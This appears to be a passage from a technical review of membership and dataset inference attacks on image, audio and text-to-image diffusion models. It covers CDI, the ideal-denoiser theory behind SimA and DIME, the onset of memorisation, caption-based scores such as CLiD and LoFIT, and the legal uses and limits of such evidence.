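As with the small models, differences in how hard the images are to denoise probably matter more than random noise. SecMI and PIA draw no random noise, yet they failed too, and averaging the loss over five draws gave only 1.92% on LAION-mi.

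Qi and colleagues suggest another reason for the failure of attacks like PFAMI, which compare an image with altered copies. Stable Diffusion compresses each image with an encoder before adding noise. They argue that the encoder smooths away small alterations, so the model receives almost identical inputs for the image and its copies. This may weaken PFAMI in particular, but it can't explain the general failure, because the fine-tuned model uses the same encoder.

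### Pooling evidence from many works

The main reply to these results is that an owner rarely cares about a single image. A photo agency, for example, wants to know whether a developer used its catalogue. Dataset inference tests thousands of photographs together, which may work even when the scores are too weak to judge one.

Suppose the agency compares the average score of n suspect photographs with that of n photographs that the developer cannot have used. A one-sided test at the 1% level has a 50% chance of detecting the gap of 0.08 standard deviations when n is about 1,600, and a 95% chance when n is about 4,700.

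Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024), in *CDI*, reduce these numbers by combining several scores. CDI works like this:

1. The owner provides published works that the developer may have used and an equal number of unpublished works of the same kind.
2. An arbitrator with access to the model computes several scores for every work, including the plain loss, SecMI and PIA.
3. The arbitrator trains a simple classifier (a logistic regression) on four-fifths of the works to combine these scores into one, and applies it to the remaining fifth. Repeating this five times gives every work a score from a classifier that did not train on it.
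4. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads, checks whether the published works score higher. If the p-value is below 0.01, the arbitrator concludes that the developer used them.

CDI adds three new scores. The first combines losses from ten timesteps. The second measures how well the model restores the parts of the compressed image that most affect the loss, after CDI replaces them with noise. For the third, CDI searches for a change to the noisy image that lowers the loss, and records the size of both the change and the drop in loss.

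Dubiński and colleagues tested CDI on eight models trained on ImageNet or COCO, with the official training and test images as members and non-members. No single-image attack identified more than 5.6% of members at 1% FPR on any model. The table gives the number of published works CDI needed for a p-value below 0.01, and how often it would detect a set of 1,000 works.

| Model | Published works needed | Detection rate with 1,000 works |
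|---|---|---|
| LDM256 | 6,000 | 25% |
| U-ViT256 | 3,000 | 63% |
| DiT256 | 2,000 | 93% |
| U-ViT512 | 2,000 | 74% |
| DiT512 | 1,000 | 94% |
| U-ViT256, unconditional | 300 | 100% |
| U-ViT256, text-to-image | 200 | 100% |
| U-ViT256, text-to-image, deeper | 70 | 100% |

The owner also needs an equal number of unpublished works, so the hardest model to test requires 12,000 works in total. An arbitrator who can see only the model's noise predictions needs about a third more works. On some models, CDI still worked when the developer had trained on fewer than half of the published works.

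With its t-test, CDI detected 93% of sets of 1,000 images on DiT256. Judging each set by its single highest-scoring image detected only 10.5%, because this method doesn't use the weak evidence from the other 999 images.

To check for false accusations, Dubiński and colleagues used only non-members in both groups, with 10,000 in the suspect group. The average p-values were between 0.38 and 0.40, far above 0.01. This is reassuring about the calculation, although an average doesn't show how often a p-value fell below 0.01. They also drew both groups at random from one test set, so the check didn't cover cases where an owner's unpublished works are unlike the published ones.

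None of these models was trained on a dataset close to LAION's size, and CDI needed more works when the training set was larger. Qi and colleagues, however, tested sets of images on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they added their caption-based score, the attack distinguished sets of 30 members from sets of 30 non-members with an AUC above 0.95. This is roughly the result expected from averaging 30 scores with an AUC of 0.66 each.

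### Music and sound

In December 2025, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues applied the same approach to four audio models in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*. Two are diffusion models, and two are autoregressive models, which generate sound or musical notes one piece at a time. They again used Welch's t-test at the 1% level, with the models' own test data as non-members.

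| Model | Type | Training data | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANGO | Diffusion | 46,000 clips | 20 |
| AudioLDM2 | Diffusion | 29,500 hours | 300 |
| FIGARO | Autoregressive | 176,000 music files | 300 |
| AudioGen | Autoregressive | 4,000 hours | 900 |

For single clips, only TANGO leaked much. The plain loss had an AUC of 0.705 and a TPR of 16.0% at 1% FPR on TANGO, compared with an AUC of 0.523 and a TPR of zero on AudioLDM2. PIA had an AUC of only 0.523 on TANGO, although it had beaten the plain loss on CIFAR-10 and several speech datasets.

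Proboszcz and colleagues note that most of these sample sizes are larger than a single artist's output, particularly since one of the main datasets uses clips of only ten seconds. A record company could supply samples that large. Proboszcz and colleagues also ask developers to set aside test data and publish how they split the data, so that outsiders can run such tests properly.

### The need for comparable unused works

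Dataset inference assumes that the published and unpublished works differ only in whether the developer could have trained on them. Dubiński and colleagues suggest using an artist's sketches or unreleased pieces as the unpublished works. But artists usually publish their better work, and a finished painting differs from a sketch. The model may score the two sets differently for these reasons alone.

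Pooling makes this problem worse. With 4,700 works on each side, the test has a 95% chance of detecting a gap of 0.08 standard deviations, whatever caused it. A difference in style of that size would therefore lead to a false accusation 95% of the time instead of 1%.

Dataset inference can wrongly report that a language model trained on text it never saw, even when the texts being compared are carefully matched. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested this on blog posts by a single author, all from one subject area and split at random. After the researchers trained a model on one part, dataset inference wrongly reported that the model had also trained on posts it had not seen. The groups differed too little for simple classifiers to tell them apart easily. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that just over 60% of audit outcomes across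 several methods were correct. Dataset inference worked in a controlled setting but became unreliable on published benchmarks, whose splits may not be random.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no choice of works for comparison fully solves the problem. The chance of a false accusation depends on how the model would treat the disputed work if it had not trained on it. Suppose models trained without a drawing give it a low loss half the time, by luck, and always give other unused drawings a high loss. Testing the attack on those other drawings would show an FPR of zero, but the chance of a false accusation over the first drawing is 50%. Retraining the model many times without that drawing would reveal this, but nobody outside the company can do that.

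They also point out that publishing a work changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removed every passage of the books from its training data, the model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the text, because it trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. Comparing the published book with a version that uses the other name would wrongly suggest that the model trained on the book.

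*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* describes a method that creates the missing comparison set by generating an altered version of each suspect image and treating these versions as non-members. It also passes the originals through the generator's encoder and decoder, so that both groups carry the same traces of processing. It then estimates what share of the originals the developer used for training.

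On a 1.5-billion-parameter autoregressive image model, the best estimate was off by 6 percentage points on average. On the one diffusion model tested, the average error was between 22 and 28 points, depending on the estimator, so a true share of 50% could easily be estimated as 25% or 75%. With real non-members, the errors on that model were only 7 to 10 points. The synthetic images are therefore still a poor substitute for real non-members when the target is a diffusion model.

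Zhang and colleagues recommend a test that the owner prepares before publishing. The owner picks a meaningless string, called a canary, at random from a large set and hides it in the work. Later, the owner ranks all the strings in the set by the model's loss on them. If the model did not train on the work, the chance that the real canary is among the k lowest losses is at most

k / (number of strings in the set)

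With 1,000 strings and k = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%, and the test doesn't require retraining the model or finding comparable works. The paper also endorses watermarks, which rely on a similar random choice, and getting the model to reproduce long passages of a work. Canaries and watermarks don't help an artist whose drawings have been online for years.

### Courts and regulators

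Dubiński and colleagues designed CDI for legal proceedings, motivated partly by Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Liang and You doubt that membership inference would help in such cases. They read copyright law as requiring a plaintiff to show that the defendant's work is substantially similar to the original, while an attack returns only a yes or a no. Zhang and colleagues observe that plaintiffs typically show that the model can reproduce part of their work, which is stronger evidence.

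The method with synthetic non-members estimates the percentage of a collection that a developer used, because that share may also affect whether the use is fair. US copyright law makes the "amount and substantiality of the portion used" one factor in that decision.

A developer could also challenge the evidence by testing the attack on near-copies. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. The developer could then show a judge these mistakes and argue that the attack detects a type of image, not the plaintiff's own. This objection is especially hard to answer for web images, since about 30% of the images in the English part of LAION are duplicates and the model may have trained on a copy from another site.

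A separate question under European data protection law is whether a trained model still contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that national authorities should assess each claim of anonymity individually. Among other factors, authorities must consider how likely it is that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set. *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024), a summary of the opinion by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists membership inference among the attacks that developers should test their models against.

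A developer can hold back a random sample before training and measure false positives on it. SecMI alone would not be enough for this test because it detected almost nothing on the matched LAION images. On the same images, the gradient classifiers flagged members more than twice as often as non-members.

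## What an ideal denoiser reveals about its training set (2025–2026)

Until 2025, designers of attacks on diffusion models mostly picked their scores by intuition and kept the ones that worked. SimA (September 2025) and DIME (August 2026) start from the formula for the noise predictor with the lowest possible denoising loss on a finite training set. This formula shows how each training image affects the predicted noise. Real networks only approximate it, and how closely they do so depends on the number of training images and the length of training.

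### The noise predictor with the lowest loss

Do and Alabi prove the formula in a few lines. Write σ for the weight of the noise, √(1−ᾱ_t), and suppose the network receives a noisy input g. Any training image x_i could have produced g. If x_i did, the noise was

(g − √ᾱ_t·x_i) / σ

The network has to give a single prediction for g, whichever image it came from. Small amounts of noise are more likely than large ones, so training images close to g are more likely sources than distant ones. The probability that x_i was the source is

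r_i(g) = exp(−‖g − √ᾱ_t·x_i‖² / (2σ²)) / (the sum of the same expression over all training images)

These weights add up to 1. The average squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The ideal prediction is therefore

ε*(g, t) = (g − √ᾱ_t·Σ_i r_i(g)·x_i) / σ

So the ideal denoiser subtracts a weighted average of the training images from its input and divides by σ. We can also work out its error on a candidate image x. If ε is the noise added to x, then

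ε − ε*(g, t) = √ᾱ_t·(Σ_i r_i(g)·x_i − x) / σ

The ideal denoising loss measures how far the candidate lies from a weighted average of training images. As σ shrinks, nearly all the weight shifts to the nearest training image. If the candidate is a member, that image is the candidate itself, so the error vanishes; otherwise it is a different image, and dividing the distance by a small σ makes the error large.

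### An example with two training points

Suppose each "image" is a single number and the training set contains −1 and 1. Let √ᾱ_t = 0.995 and σ = 0.1, roughly t = 27 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. The table gives the ideal prediction for three candidates, first with no noise added and then with a noise draw of ε = 0.5.

| Candidate | Predicted noise, none added | Predicted noise, ε = 0.5 added | Loss for that draw |
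|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (member) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 (non-member) | −4.98 | −4.48 | 24.8 |
| 0 (non-member) | 0 | −9.45 | 99 |

For the member, the noisy input is 0.995 + 0.05 = 1.045. Almost all the weight falls on the training point 1, and the prediction is (1.045 − 0.995)/0.1 = 0.5, which is correct. For the candidate 0.5, the noisy input is 0.5475. The weight again falls on 1, and the prediction is off by about 4.98. Almost any other draw of noise gives the same error, so the loss is nearly always close to 25.

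The candidate 0 lies halfway between the training points. With no noise added, each point gets half the weight, their average is 0, and the predicted noise is exactly zero, as it is for the member. Adding noise makes the weights unequal. At an input of 0.05, the training point 1 has about 21,000 times the weight of −1, and the prediction is off by nearly 10. Averaged over many draws, the candidate's loss is about 91, the highest of the three.

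### SimA

SimA, the attack from *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, uses the size of the predicted noise on the clean image as its attack score:

‖ε_θ(x, t)‖

A low SimA score suggests membership. SimA takes one query and amounts to the plain loss with the noise set to zero. It doesn't shrink the image by √ᾱ_t first, so even an ideal denoiser gives a member a score slightly above zero. In the example, the member at 1 scores (1 − 0.995)/0.1 = 0.05, and the non-member at 0.5 scores 4.95.

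The "score" in the paper's title is a different quantity, the slope of the logarithm of a probability density. Adding noise blurs the training set into a density with a peak at each well-separated training image, and the ideal predicted noise is −σ times the slope of this density's logarithm. SimA therefore checks where the slope is close to zero.

The slope is also zero between peaks, as the candidate 0 shows, so the attack can mistake a point there for a training image. The SimA paper argues that these false positives are rare with real images because such points lie at averages of training images. The average of two photographs looks like a double exposure, which an attacker would seldom have as a candidate.

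A variant called SimA-MC averages the size of the predicted noise over 10 to 30 random draws. It would also identify the midpoint in the example, 0, as a non-member, because an ideal denoiser's average is about 8.6 there and about 0.8 at the member 1.

Published true-positive rates (TPR) for SimA differ at low false-positive rates (FPR). In the 2025 tests, SimA identified 35.9% of CIFAR-10 members at 1% FPR, with an AUC of 0.905. Do and Alabi reran it on the same public model and got almost the same AUC, 0.904, but a TPR of 14.1%. The TPR of the plain loss attack also fell, from 24.1% to 6.6%, which is close to the 7% that other studies report on similar models. The SimA paper reports each attack's best value over timesteps from 0 to 300, whereas Do and Alabi chose the timestep on one half of the records and tested on the other. This difference may explain part of the gap.

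SimA did much worse on latent diffusion models, which add noise to a compressed version of the image. With the same ImageNet members and non-members, its AUC was 0.898 on a model that works on pixels and 0.561 on a latent one. The formula for the ideal denoiser still applies to latent models, but it uses distances between compressed images. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) found that SimA had a higher AUC on images where the decoder strongly distorts the surrounding space.

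On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SimA had an AUC of 0.633 when the non-members came from the part of LAION with translated captions. The plain loss had an AUC of 0.370 on the same images, so the non-members were probably easier to denoise for reasons unrelated to training. In the CopyMark tests, which used more closely matched images, similar scores showed little signal.

### DIME's second term

Do and Alabi built DIME, short for Denoiser Ideal Membership Error, to identify non-members that have several training images around them. The average of those images can be close to the candidate even if none of them closely resembles it. DIME therefore also measures how spread out the images are.

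To define the measure, pick a training image at random with the weights r_i(g) that the ideal denoiser uses at g = √ᾱ_t·x, with no noise added. Let Y be that image multiplied by √ᾱ_t. The membership error is the average squared distance from Y to the candidate:

M = E‖Y − √ᾱ_t·x‖²

An average squared distance always splits into the squared distance to the mean and the variance around the mean. This gives

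M = σ²B² + V

where B is the size of the ideal predicted noise, essentially SimA's score, and V is the variance of Y summed over all pixels. Do and Alabi call V the crowding term. In the example, M is 0 for the member. For the non-member 0.5 it is 0.25, all from the first term, and for the non-member 0 it is 0.99, all from the second.

An attacker can't compute V directly without knowing the training set. But when a candidate lies between several training images, a small step changes their weights, and so changes the predicted noise. DIME uses this to estimate both terms from the same queries:

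1. Form g = √ᾱ_t·x and read the predicted noise there.
2. Draw q lists of random signs, z_1, …, z_q, with one +1 or −1 for each colour value.
3. Query the network at each shifted input g + γσ·z_k, where γ sets the size of the step.
4. Average the sizes of these q predictions to get B̂.
5. For each step, multiply the change in the prediction by z_k, add up the results over all colour values and divide by γσ. Average over the q steps to get V̂.
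6. Compute cos φ·B̂² + sin φ·V̂, and answer "member" if the result is at or below a threshold.

The attack takes q + 1 queries, so the cheapest version takes two.

For small steps, V̂ averages d/σ − V/σ³, where d is the number of colour values, so it falls as the spread rises. In the example, a step of 0.001 from the member 1 changes the ideal prediction by 0.01, so V̂ is 10. The same step from the non-member 0 changes it by −0.98, so V̂ is about −980. Substituting this relation into the formula for M shows that M ranks candidates in the same order as B² − σV̂, so the exact weight on V̂ is negative. Do and Alabi choose the angle φ from labelled data because a real network may estimate one term better than the other.

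### DIME's results

The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR in Do and Alabi's tests. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests use the models released with SecMI, and the ImageNet tests use Guided Diffusion, a public pixel-based model.

| Attack | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10-U | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 1 | 6.6% | 9.4% | 52.1% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| PIA | 2 | 14.2% | 15.3% | 70.5% | 9.8% | 1.1% |
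| SecMI | About 12 | 10.5% | 13.3% | 57.8% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| SimA | 1 | 14.1% | 13.6% | 62.7% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| SimA-MC | 30 | 16.1% | 18.9% | 79.8% | 12.9% | 1.9% |
| DIME | 2 | 30.9% | 22.8% | 86.2% | 11.6% | 14.3% |
| DIME | 31 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 98.0% | 18.8% | 15.3% |

On CIFAR-10, DIME identified 50.8% of members and SimA-MC identified 16.1%, while the AUC rose only from 0.920 to 0.939. Most of the improvement is therefore at the top of the ranking, as expected if the second term removed non-members that looked like members. If the insurer from the first section used DIME on 10,000 scans, 100 of them members, and these rates held, about a third of the flagged scans would be members.

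The comparison leaves out some strong competing attacks. In earlier tests on similar CIFAR-10 models, PIAN did as well as two-query DIME, and PIA combined with OMS did better than DIME with 31 queries. The models may differ, so ranking the attacks would require testing them on the same model.

Some of the ImageNet scores may also reflect differences between collections, because the non-members came from ImageNetV2, a separate collection that imitates the original. SimA-MC's TPR at 1% FPR on ImageNet fell from 9.3% with 10 draws to 1.9% with 30, which suggests that the figures at this FPR are unstable.

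DIME also needs more knowledge than a plain threshold does. Do and Alabi chose t, γ and φ by trying many combinations on half of the labelled members and non-members. The attack did little better than guessing against models trained with differential privacy.

### Where real networks differ from the formula

On the four models of small images, DIME worked best at early timesteps but not the earliest, much as the plain loss did in the 2023 timestep sweeps. Based on the formula, the attack should work best at the lowest timestep, where the nearest training image has all the weight.

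Do and Alabi attribute this to the sharp boundaries in the ideal prediction. In the two-point example, the prediction changes sign at 0, halfway between the training points. With σ = 0.1, the weights go from 90:10 to 10:90 over a distance of 0.022, and the predictions on the two sides differ by about 20. With σ = 0.01, the distance shrinks to 0.00022 and the difference grows to about 200. A real network is much smoother and doesn't reproduce such jumps.

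The SimA paper adds that at the lowest timesteps, training inputs lie very close to the training images. The network has few inputs to learn from in the gaps between images, so its predictions there are erratic. More noise fills these gaps, but too much makes the inputs from all images overlap, and the prediction then depends on the average of the whole training set.

Guided Diffusion was the exception, since DIME worked best on it at the earliest timesteps. Do and Alabi suggest that its 550 million weights let it fit the ideal prediction more closely than the smaller models, which have 35 million. That is plausible, but the models also differ in image size, training data and the use of class labels.

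The difference between theory and practice is probably even larger for the crowding term. If a CIFAR-10 candidate differs from its nearest training image by 0.25 in each of its 3,072 colour values, on a scale from −1 to 1, the squared distance is 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192. A second-nearest image at a squared distance of 194 would then get only about a six-thousandth of the nearest image's weight from the ideal denoiser at t = 100. Exact ties like the one at 0 must be very rare with so many colour values, so an ideal denoiser's V would be close to zero for almost every candidate.

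V̂ must therefore be measuring something about real networks that the formula doesn't contain. Perhaps a smooth network behaves as if it averaged over a much wider neighbourhood of training images. V̂ might also help correct for how hard an image is to denoise. Do and Alabi found that DIME beats SimA-MC with the exact ideal denoiser, but on small synthetic training sets of 10 to 1,000 points. They leave the relation between the ideal denoiser and trained networks as an open problem.

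### When memorisation starts

A network that matched the ideal denoiser would be useless as a generator, because it could only reproduce its training images. Large networks have enough weights to come close to the ideal denoiser, yet many generate new images. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network first learns what the images have in common and only much later learns the individual images.

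Researchers trained networks with about 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces, at 32 × 32 pixels. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces. The number of steps before copies of training images began to appear grew in proportion to the number of faces, at about 300 steps per face. With 1,024 faces, none of the generated images were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were after 1.62 million.

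At low noise, the losses on training faces and on other faces were almost identical early in training. They later separated, again at a time proportional to the number of training faces, but before the model began copying them. An attack on the denoising loss can therefore succeed on a model that never reproduces a training image.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportionality. They defined the start of memorisation as the step where the gap between validation and training loss passes a fixed value. For networks with about 500 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, they fitted the relation on sets of up to 2,048 images and predicted the start for 16,384 images with an error of 12%.

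Another of their experiments shows why an attacker has so little to detect before this point. They trained two models on sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs with no photograph in common, then generated images from the same random noise. Before memorisation started, the two models produced nearly identical images. Afterwards, the images diverged, and each model's output became more like its own training set.

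The formula for the ideal denoiser helps to explain the delay. At low noise, its prediction has a sharp local feature around each training image. With n training images, only one training input in n falls near any given image, so each feature accounts for 1/n of the average loss. In a simplified model of a network, kernel regression, Favero and colleagues show that the time needed to learn such a feature is at least proportional to

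n / σ^ν

where ν is 1 or 2 for two common choices of kernel. Halving the noise level therefore doubles or quadruples the time. This might also explain why the best timestep is low but not the lowest, since the features at the lowest noise levels are the last that training would reach.

More training images can also make memorisation impossible, however long training lasts, because the network has too few weights to represent every local feature. Even then, a small gap between test and training loss remains in a solvable model that Bonnaire and colleagues analysed. Wider networks, by contrast, began to memorise sooner.

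### Models trained in few passes

These results suggest why the denoising loss says so little about a pretrained model's members. Suppose a developer makes E passes over n images in batches of b images. This takes E·n/b steps. If memorisation starts after c·n steps, for some constant c that depends on the network and the training method, then training has covered this fraction of the way to memorisation:

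(E·n/b) / (c·n) = E / (b·c)

A larger training set does not by itself protect members if the developer keeps the number of passes and the batch size the same. Memorisation takes more training steps when there are more images, but so does the same number of passes, and the two effects cancel out.

Both groups stress that repetition alone doesn't determine when memorisation starts. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this with training sets of between 128 and 512 faces, using the whole set in every step. After a given number of steps, each model had used every face equally often, but the models with more faces memorised later. The formula fits this result, since b equals n here. Each appearance of an image contributes only 1/b of an update, so it counts for less in a larger batch.

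Favero and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 8,192 captioned images in batches of 16. The losses separated at around 8,192 steps, or 16 passes, which makes c about 1. By 262,144 steps, the model was reproducing some of its training images. If c were the same for pretraining, one pass in batches of 2,000 would be only 1/2,000 of the steps needed for memorisation. This is a very rough estimate, because pretraining starts from random weights and developers often use a higher learning rate with larger batches.

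The constant varies widely between set-ups. With 32,768 faces, the test loss in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiment stayed close to the training loss after 11 million steps, or about 170,000 passes through the data. The CIFAR-10 models in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had 25,000 training images and leaked heavily within a few thousand passes. The optimiser may partly explain the difference. Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum for their faces. When they tried Adam, the optimiser that most developers of diffusion models use, on synthetic data, memorisation began after far fewer steps, though the number of steps still grew in proportion to the number of training records.

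Neither group ran a membership attack, and a small average gap doesn't rule out leakage, because an average over the whole training set can hide a few exposed images. In a web collection, those are most likely to be duplicates. An image with 100 copies has 100 times the usual weight in the loss, so by the argument from local features, a model would begin to memorise it after about a hundredth of the steps needed for an image that appears once.

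## Scores that use the caption (2024–2026)

Developers train text-to-image models on pairs of images and captions. The network receives the caption c as a third input, so its noise prediction is ε_θ(x_t, t, c). Since 2024, several groups have built attack scores that measure how this prediction changes when the attacker changes the caption. On lightly fine-tuned models, these scores identify many members, while the plain denoising loss does little better than guessing. The scores help much less on pretrained models.

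### CLiD

In *Membership Inference on Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Conditional Likelihood Discrepancy*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that a model overfits the link between an image and its caption more than it overfits the image alone. Developers usually crop and flip training images at random but seldom change the captions. To test this, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 2,500 COCO photographs and generated new images from members' and non-members' captions. Measured by Fréchet inception distance, the images generated from members' captions were closer to the real photographs, and the difference between members and non-members was largest with the full captions.

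Their score, Conditional Likelihood Discrepancy (CLiD), is the loss under an empty caption, written ∅, minus the loss under the original one:

E[‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²]

A high score suggests membership. Most text-to-image models can handle an empty caption because their developers blank out some captions during training.

Suppose a street scene from the training set has a loss of 0.100 without its caption and 0.080 with it, while a picture of a clear sky from outside the training set has losses of 0.060 and 0.057. Ranking by plain loss makes the sky look more likely to be a member, because its loss is lower. CLiD uses the drop in loss when the caption is added, which is 0.020 for the street scene and 0.003 for the sky, so it ranks the street scene first.

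The name comes from a link to probability. The negative of a suitably weighted denoising loss is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to an image. If we treat the bound as the log-probability itself, CLiD estimates

log p(x | c) − log p(x)

which is how much the caption raises the probability of the image. This is only an approximation, because the difference between two bounds needn't be close to the difference between the true values, and CLiD also leaves out the weights. By Bayes' rule, the same quantity equals log p(c | x) − log p(c), so it also measures how well the image predicts the caption. A non-member with an unusually precise caption can therefore score high too.

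Zhai and colleagues use four reduced captions. One is empty, and in the other three they replace a growing share of the most important words with padding. They compute the loss for these and the full caption under three noise draws, which takes 15 queries. They then combine the average loss difference with the plain loss, either in a weighted sum or through a small classifier, and choose the weight and threshold on a shadow model.

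### LoFIT

CLiD compares the sizes of two errors and ignores their directions. Cha and colleagues use the directions in their score, LoFIT (Local Conditional Fit). They expect that training leaves little room to improve a member's prediction by moving it towards the prediction under some other caption. The score takes four steps:

1. Add noise ε to the image, query the network with the original caption c, and compute the prediction error r = ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε.
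2. Query the network again with the same noisy image and another caption c′, and compute the shift δ = ε_θ(x_t, t, c′) − ε_θ(x_t, t, c).
3. Compute v = ⟨r, δ⟩ / ‖δ‖, where ⟨r, δ⟩ is the dot product of the error and the shift.
4. Average v over many captions, timesteps and noise draws. A high average suggests membership.

Moving the original prediction a distance s in the direction of δ changes the loss from ‖r‖² to

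‖r‖² + 2sv + s²

For a small enough step, s² is negligible, so a negative v means that the loss starts to fall and the original prediction could be improved.

Here is an invented example with noise of only two values.

| Quantity | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| True noise | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Prediction, original caption | (1.3, 0) | (1.3, 0) |
| Prediction, other caption | (1.3, 0.4) | (1.0, 0.5) |
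| Error r | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| Shift δ | (0, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| Loss, original caption | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Loss, other caption | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| v | 0 | −0.154 |

Both records have a loss of 0.09 under the original caption and 0.25 under the other caption, so neither the plain loss nor CLiD distinguishes them. For the member, the shift is at right angles to the error, and a step of 0.1 along the shift raises the loss to 0.10. For the non-member, the shift partly cancels the error. Their dot product is −0.09 and the shift has length 0.583, so v = −0.154. A step of 0.1 along this shift lowers the loss to 0.069.

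Cha and colleagues tested parts of the formula separately on a Stable Diffusion 1.4 model fine-tuned on COCO. The loss difference that CLiD uses, which equals 2⟨r, δ⟩ + ‖δ‖², had an AUC of 0.818 on its own. Dividing it by ‖δ‖ raised the AUC to 0.930, and removing the remaining ‖δ‖ term, which leaves LoFIT, raised it to 0.954. The length of the shift alone had an AUC of 0.487. Most of the gain over the loss difference came from the division, which stops a few captions with very large shifts from dominating the average, although Cha and colleagues present the shift's direction as the source of the signal.

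The alternative captions include captions of other images, the empty caption and rewrites by a language model. On COCO, small changes of wording revealed little about membership, with an average AUC of 0.679 for a single rewrite. Rewrites that described a clearly different scene averaged 0.909, and the empty caption scored 0.914.

With T timesteps, K noise draws and R alternative captions, LoFIT takes T·K·(1 + R) queries per image. On the fine-tuned models, this ranged from 176 to 2,064. An attacker can avoid most of these queries by using only the empty caption. On the COCO model, this reduces the number of queries from 752 to 32 but lowers the TPR at 1% FPR from 47.8% to 28.7%.

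### Results on fine-tuned models

The table gives the AUC of five scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the TPR at 1% FPR in brackets. Cha and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on 10,000 photographs from Flickr30k, 2,500 from COCO and 416 Pokémon pictures.

| Score | Flickr30k | COCO | Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.524 (1.3%) | 0.527 (1.8%) | 0.576 (2.9%) |
| SecMI | 0.551 (1.7%) | 0.562 (1.2%) | 0.538 (2.2%) |
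| PFAMI | 0.659 (5.2%) | 0.715 (7.3%) | 0.685 (3.1%) |
| CLiD, threshold version | 0.718 (6.3%) | 0.745 (7.2%) | 0.695 (5.8%) |
| LoFIT | 0.935 (45.4%) | 0.954 (47.8%) | 0.896 (27.2%) |

Cha and colleagues chose CLiD's weight using the test labels, which can only help CLiD, so careless tuning doesn't explain LoFIT's lead over it. Part of the lead comes from extra queries, but with 15 queries each on Flickr30k, LoFIT still led with an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.767 for the best version of CLiD.

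The newer and larger SD-XL was no safer. After fine-tuning on COCO, LoFIT reached an AUC of 0.969 and a TPR of 63.1%, and CLiD reached 0.819 and 11.4%. LoFIT also works on video models, although less reliably, with AUCs from 0.604 to 0.948 across two fine-tuned generators and two collections of clips.

SecMI's AUC of 0.562 on COCO is far below the 0.881 it averaged on small diffusion models. It also did well in earlier tests on fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, and the main reason seems to be that those models were trained for much longer. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,500 COCO images for 150,000 updates, while Cha and colleagues stopped after 1,000 updates. Zhai and colleagues report that their set-up follows the SecMI, PIA and PFAMI studies. The table compares AUCs on COCO models from both studies.

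| Fine-tuning run | Updates per training image | Plain loss | SecMI | CLiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, 150,000 updates | 60 | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.999 |
| Zhai and colleagues, 50,000 updates | 20 | 0.727 | 0.811 | 0.995 |
| The same, with random crops and flips | 20 | 0.619 | 0.654 | 0.961 |
| Cha and colleagues, 1,000 updates | 0.4 | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.745 |

Zhai and colleagues call the first run over-training. They based the third run on the ratio of about 20 updates per image in a widely used fine-tuning script, so that run is probably the closest to what developers do.

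Cha and colleagues used batches of 256 images, so 1,000 updates made about 102 passes over the data. Conference slides for *Membership Inference on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Conditional Likelihood Discrepancy* (2024) put the over-training in the PFAMI study at about 60 passes, which is what 150,000 updates on one image at a time would give. The model that leaked less therefore had far fewer updates but used each image more often, because its batches were much larger.

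This fits the fine-tuning experiment by Favero and colleagues, in which training and validation losses separated after about one update per training image. By that rough measure, Cha and colleagues stopped their run before the losses would have separated, while the longest run continued far beyond that point. The studies also differ in other training settings, so this is not a controlled comparison.

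Caption-based scores detect members earlier in training than the plain loss does. On Flickr30k, LoFIT had an AUC of 0.917 after 20,000 updates. After 40,000, its AUC was 0.994 and it identified 87.5% of members at 1% FPR. The plain loss stayed weak throughout. If a developer stops fine-tuning while the plain loss still shows no gap between members and non-members, an attacker using captions may already be able to identify most members.

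### Results on pretrained models

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with matched images from LAION, LoFIT had an AUC of 0.602, compared with 0.557 for CLiD, 0.527 for the plain loss and 0.512 for SecMI. At a 5% false-positive rate, LoFIT identified 10.1% of members. If an image had a 50% chance of being a member before the test, a flag at this threshold would raise that chance to 67%.

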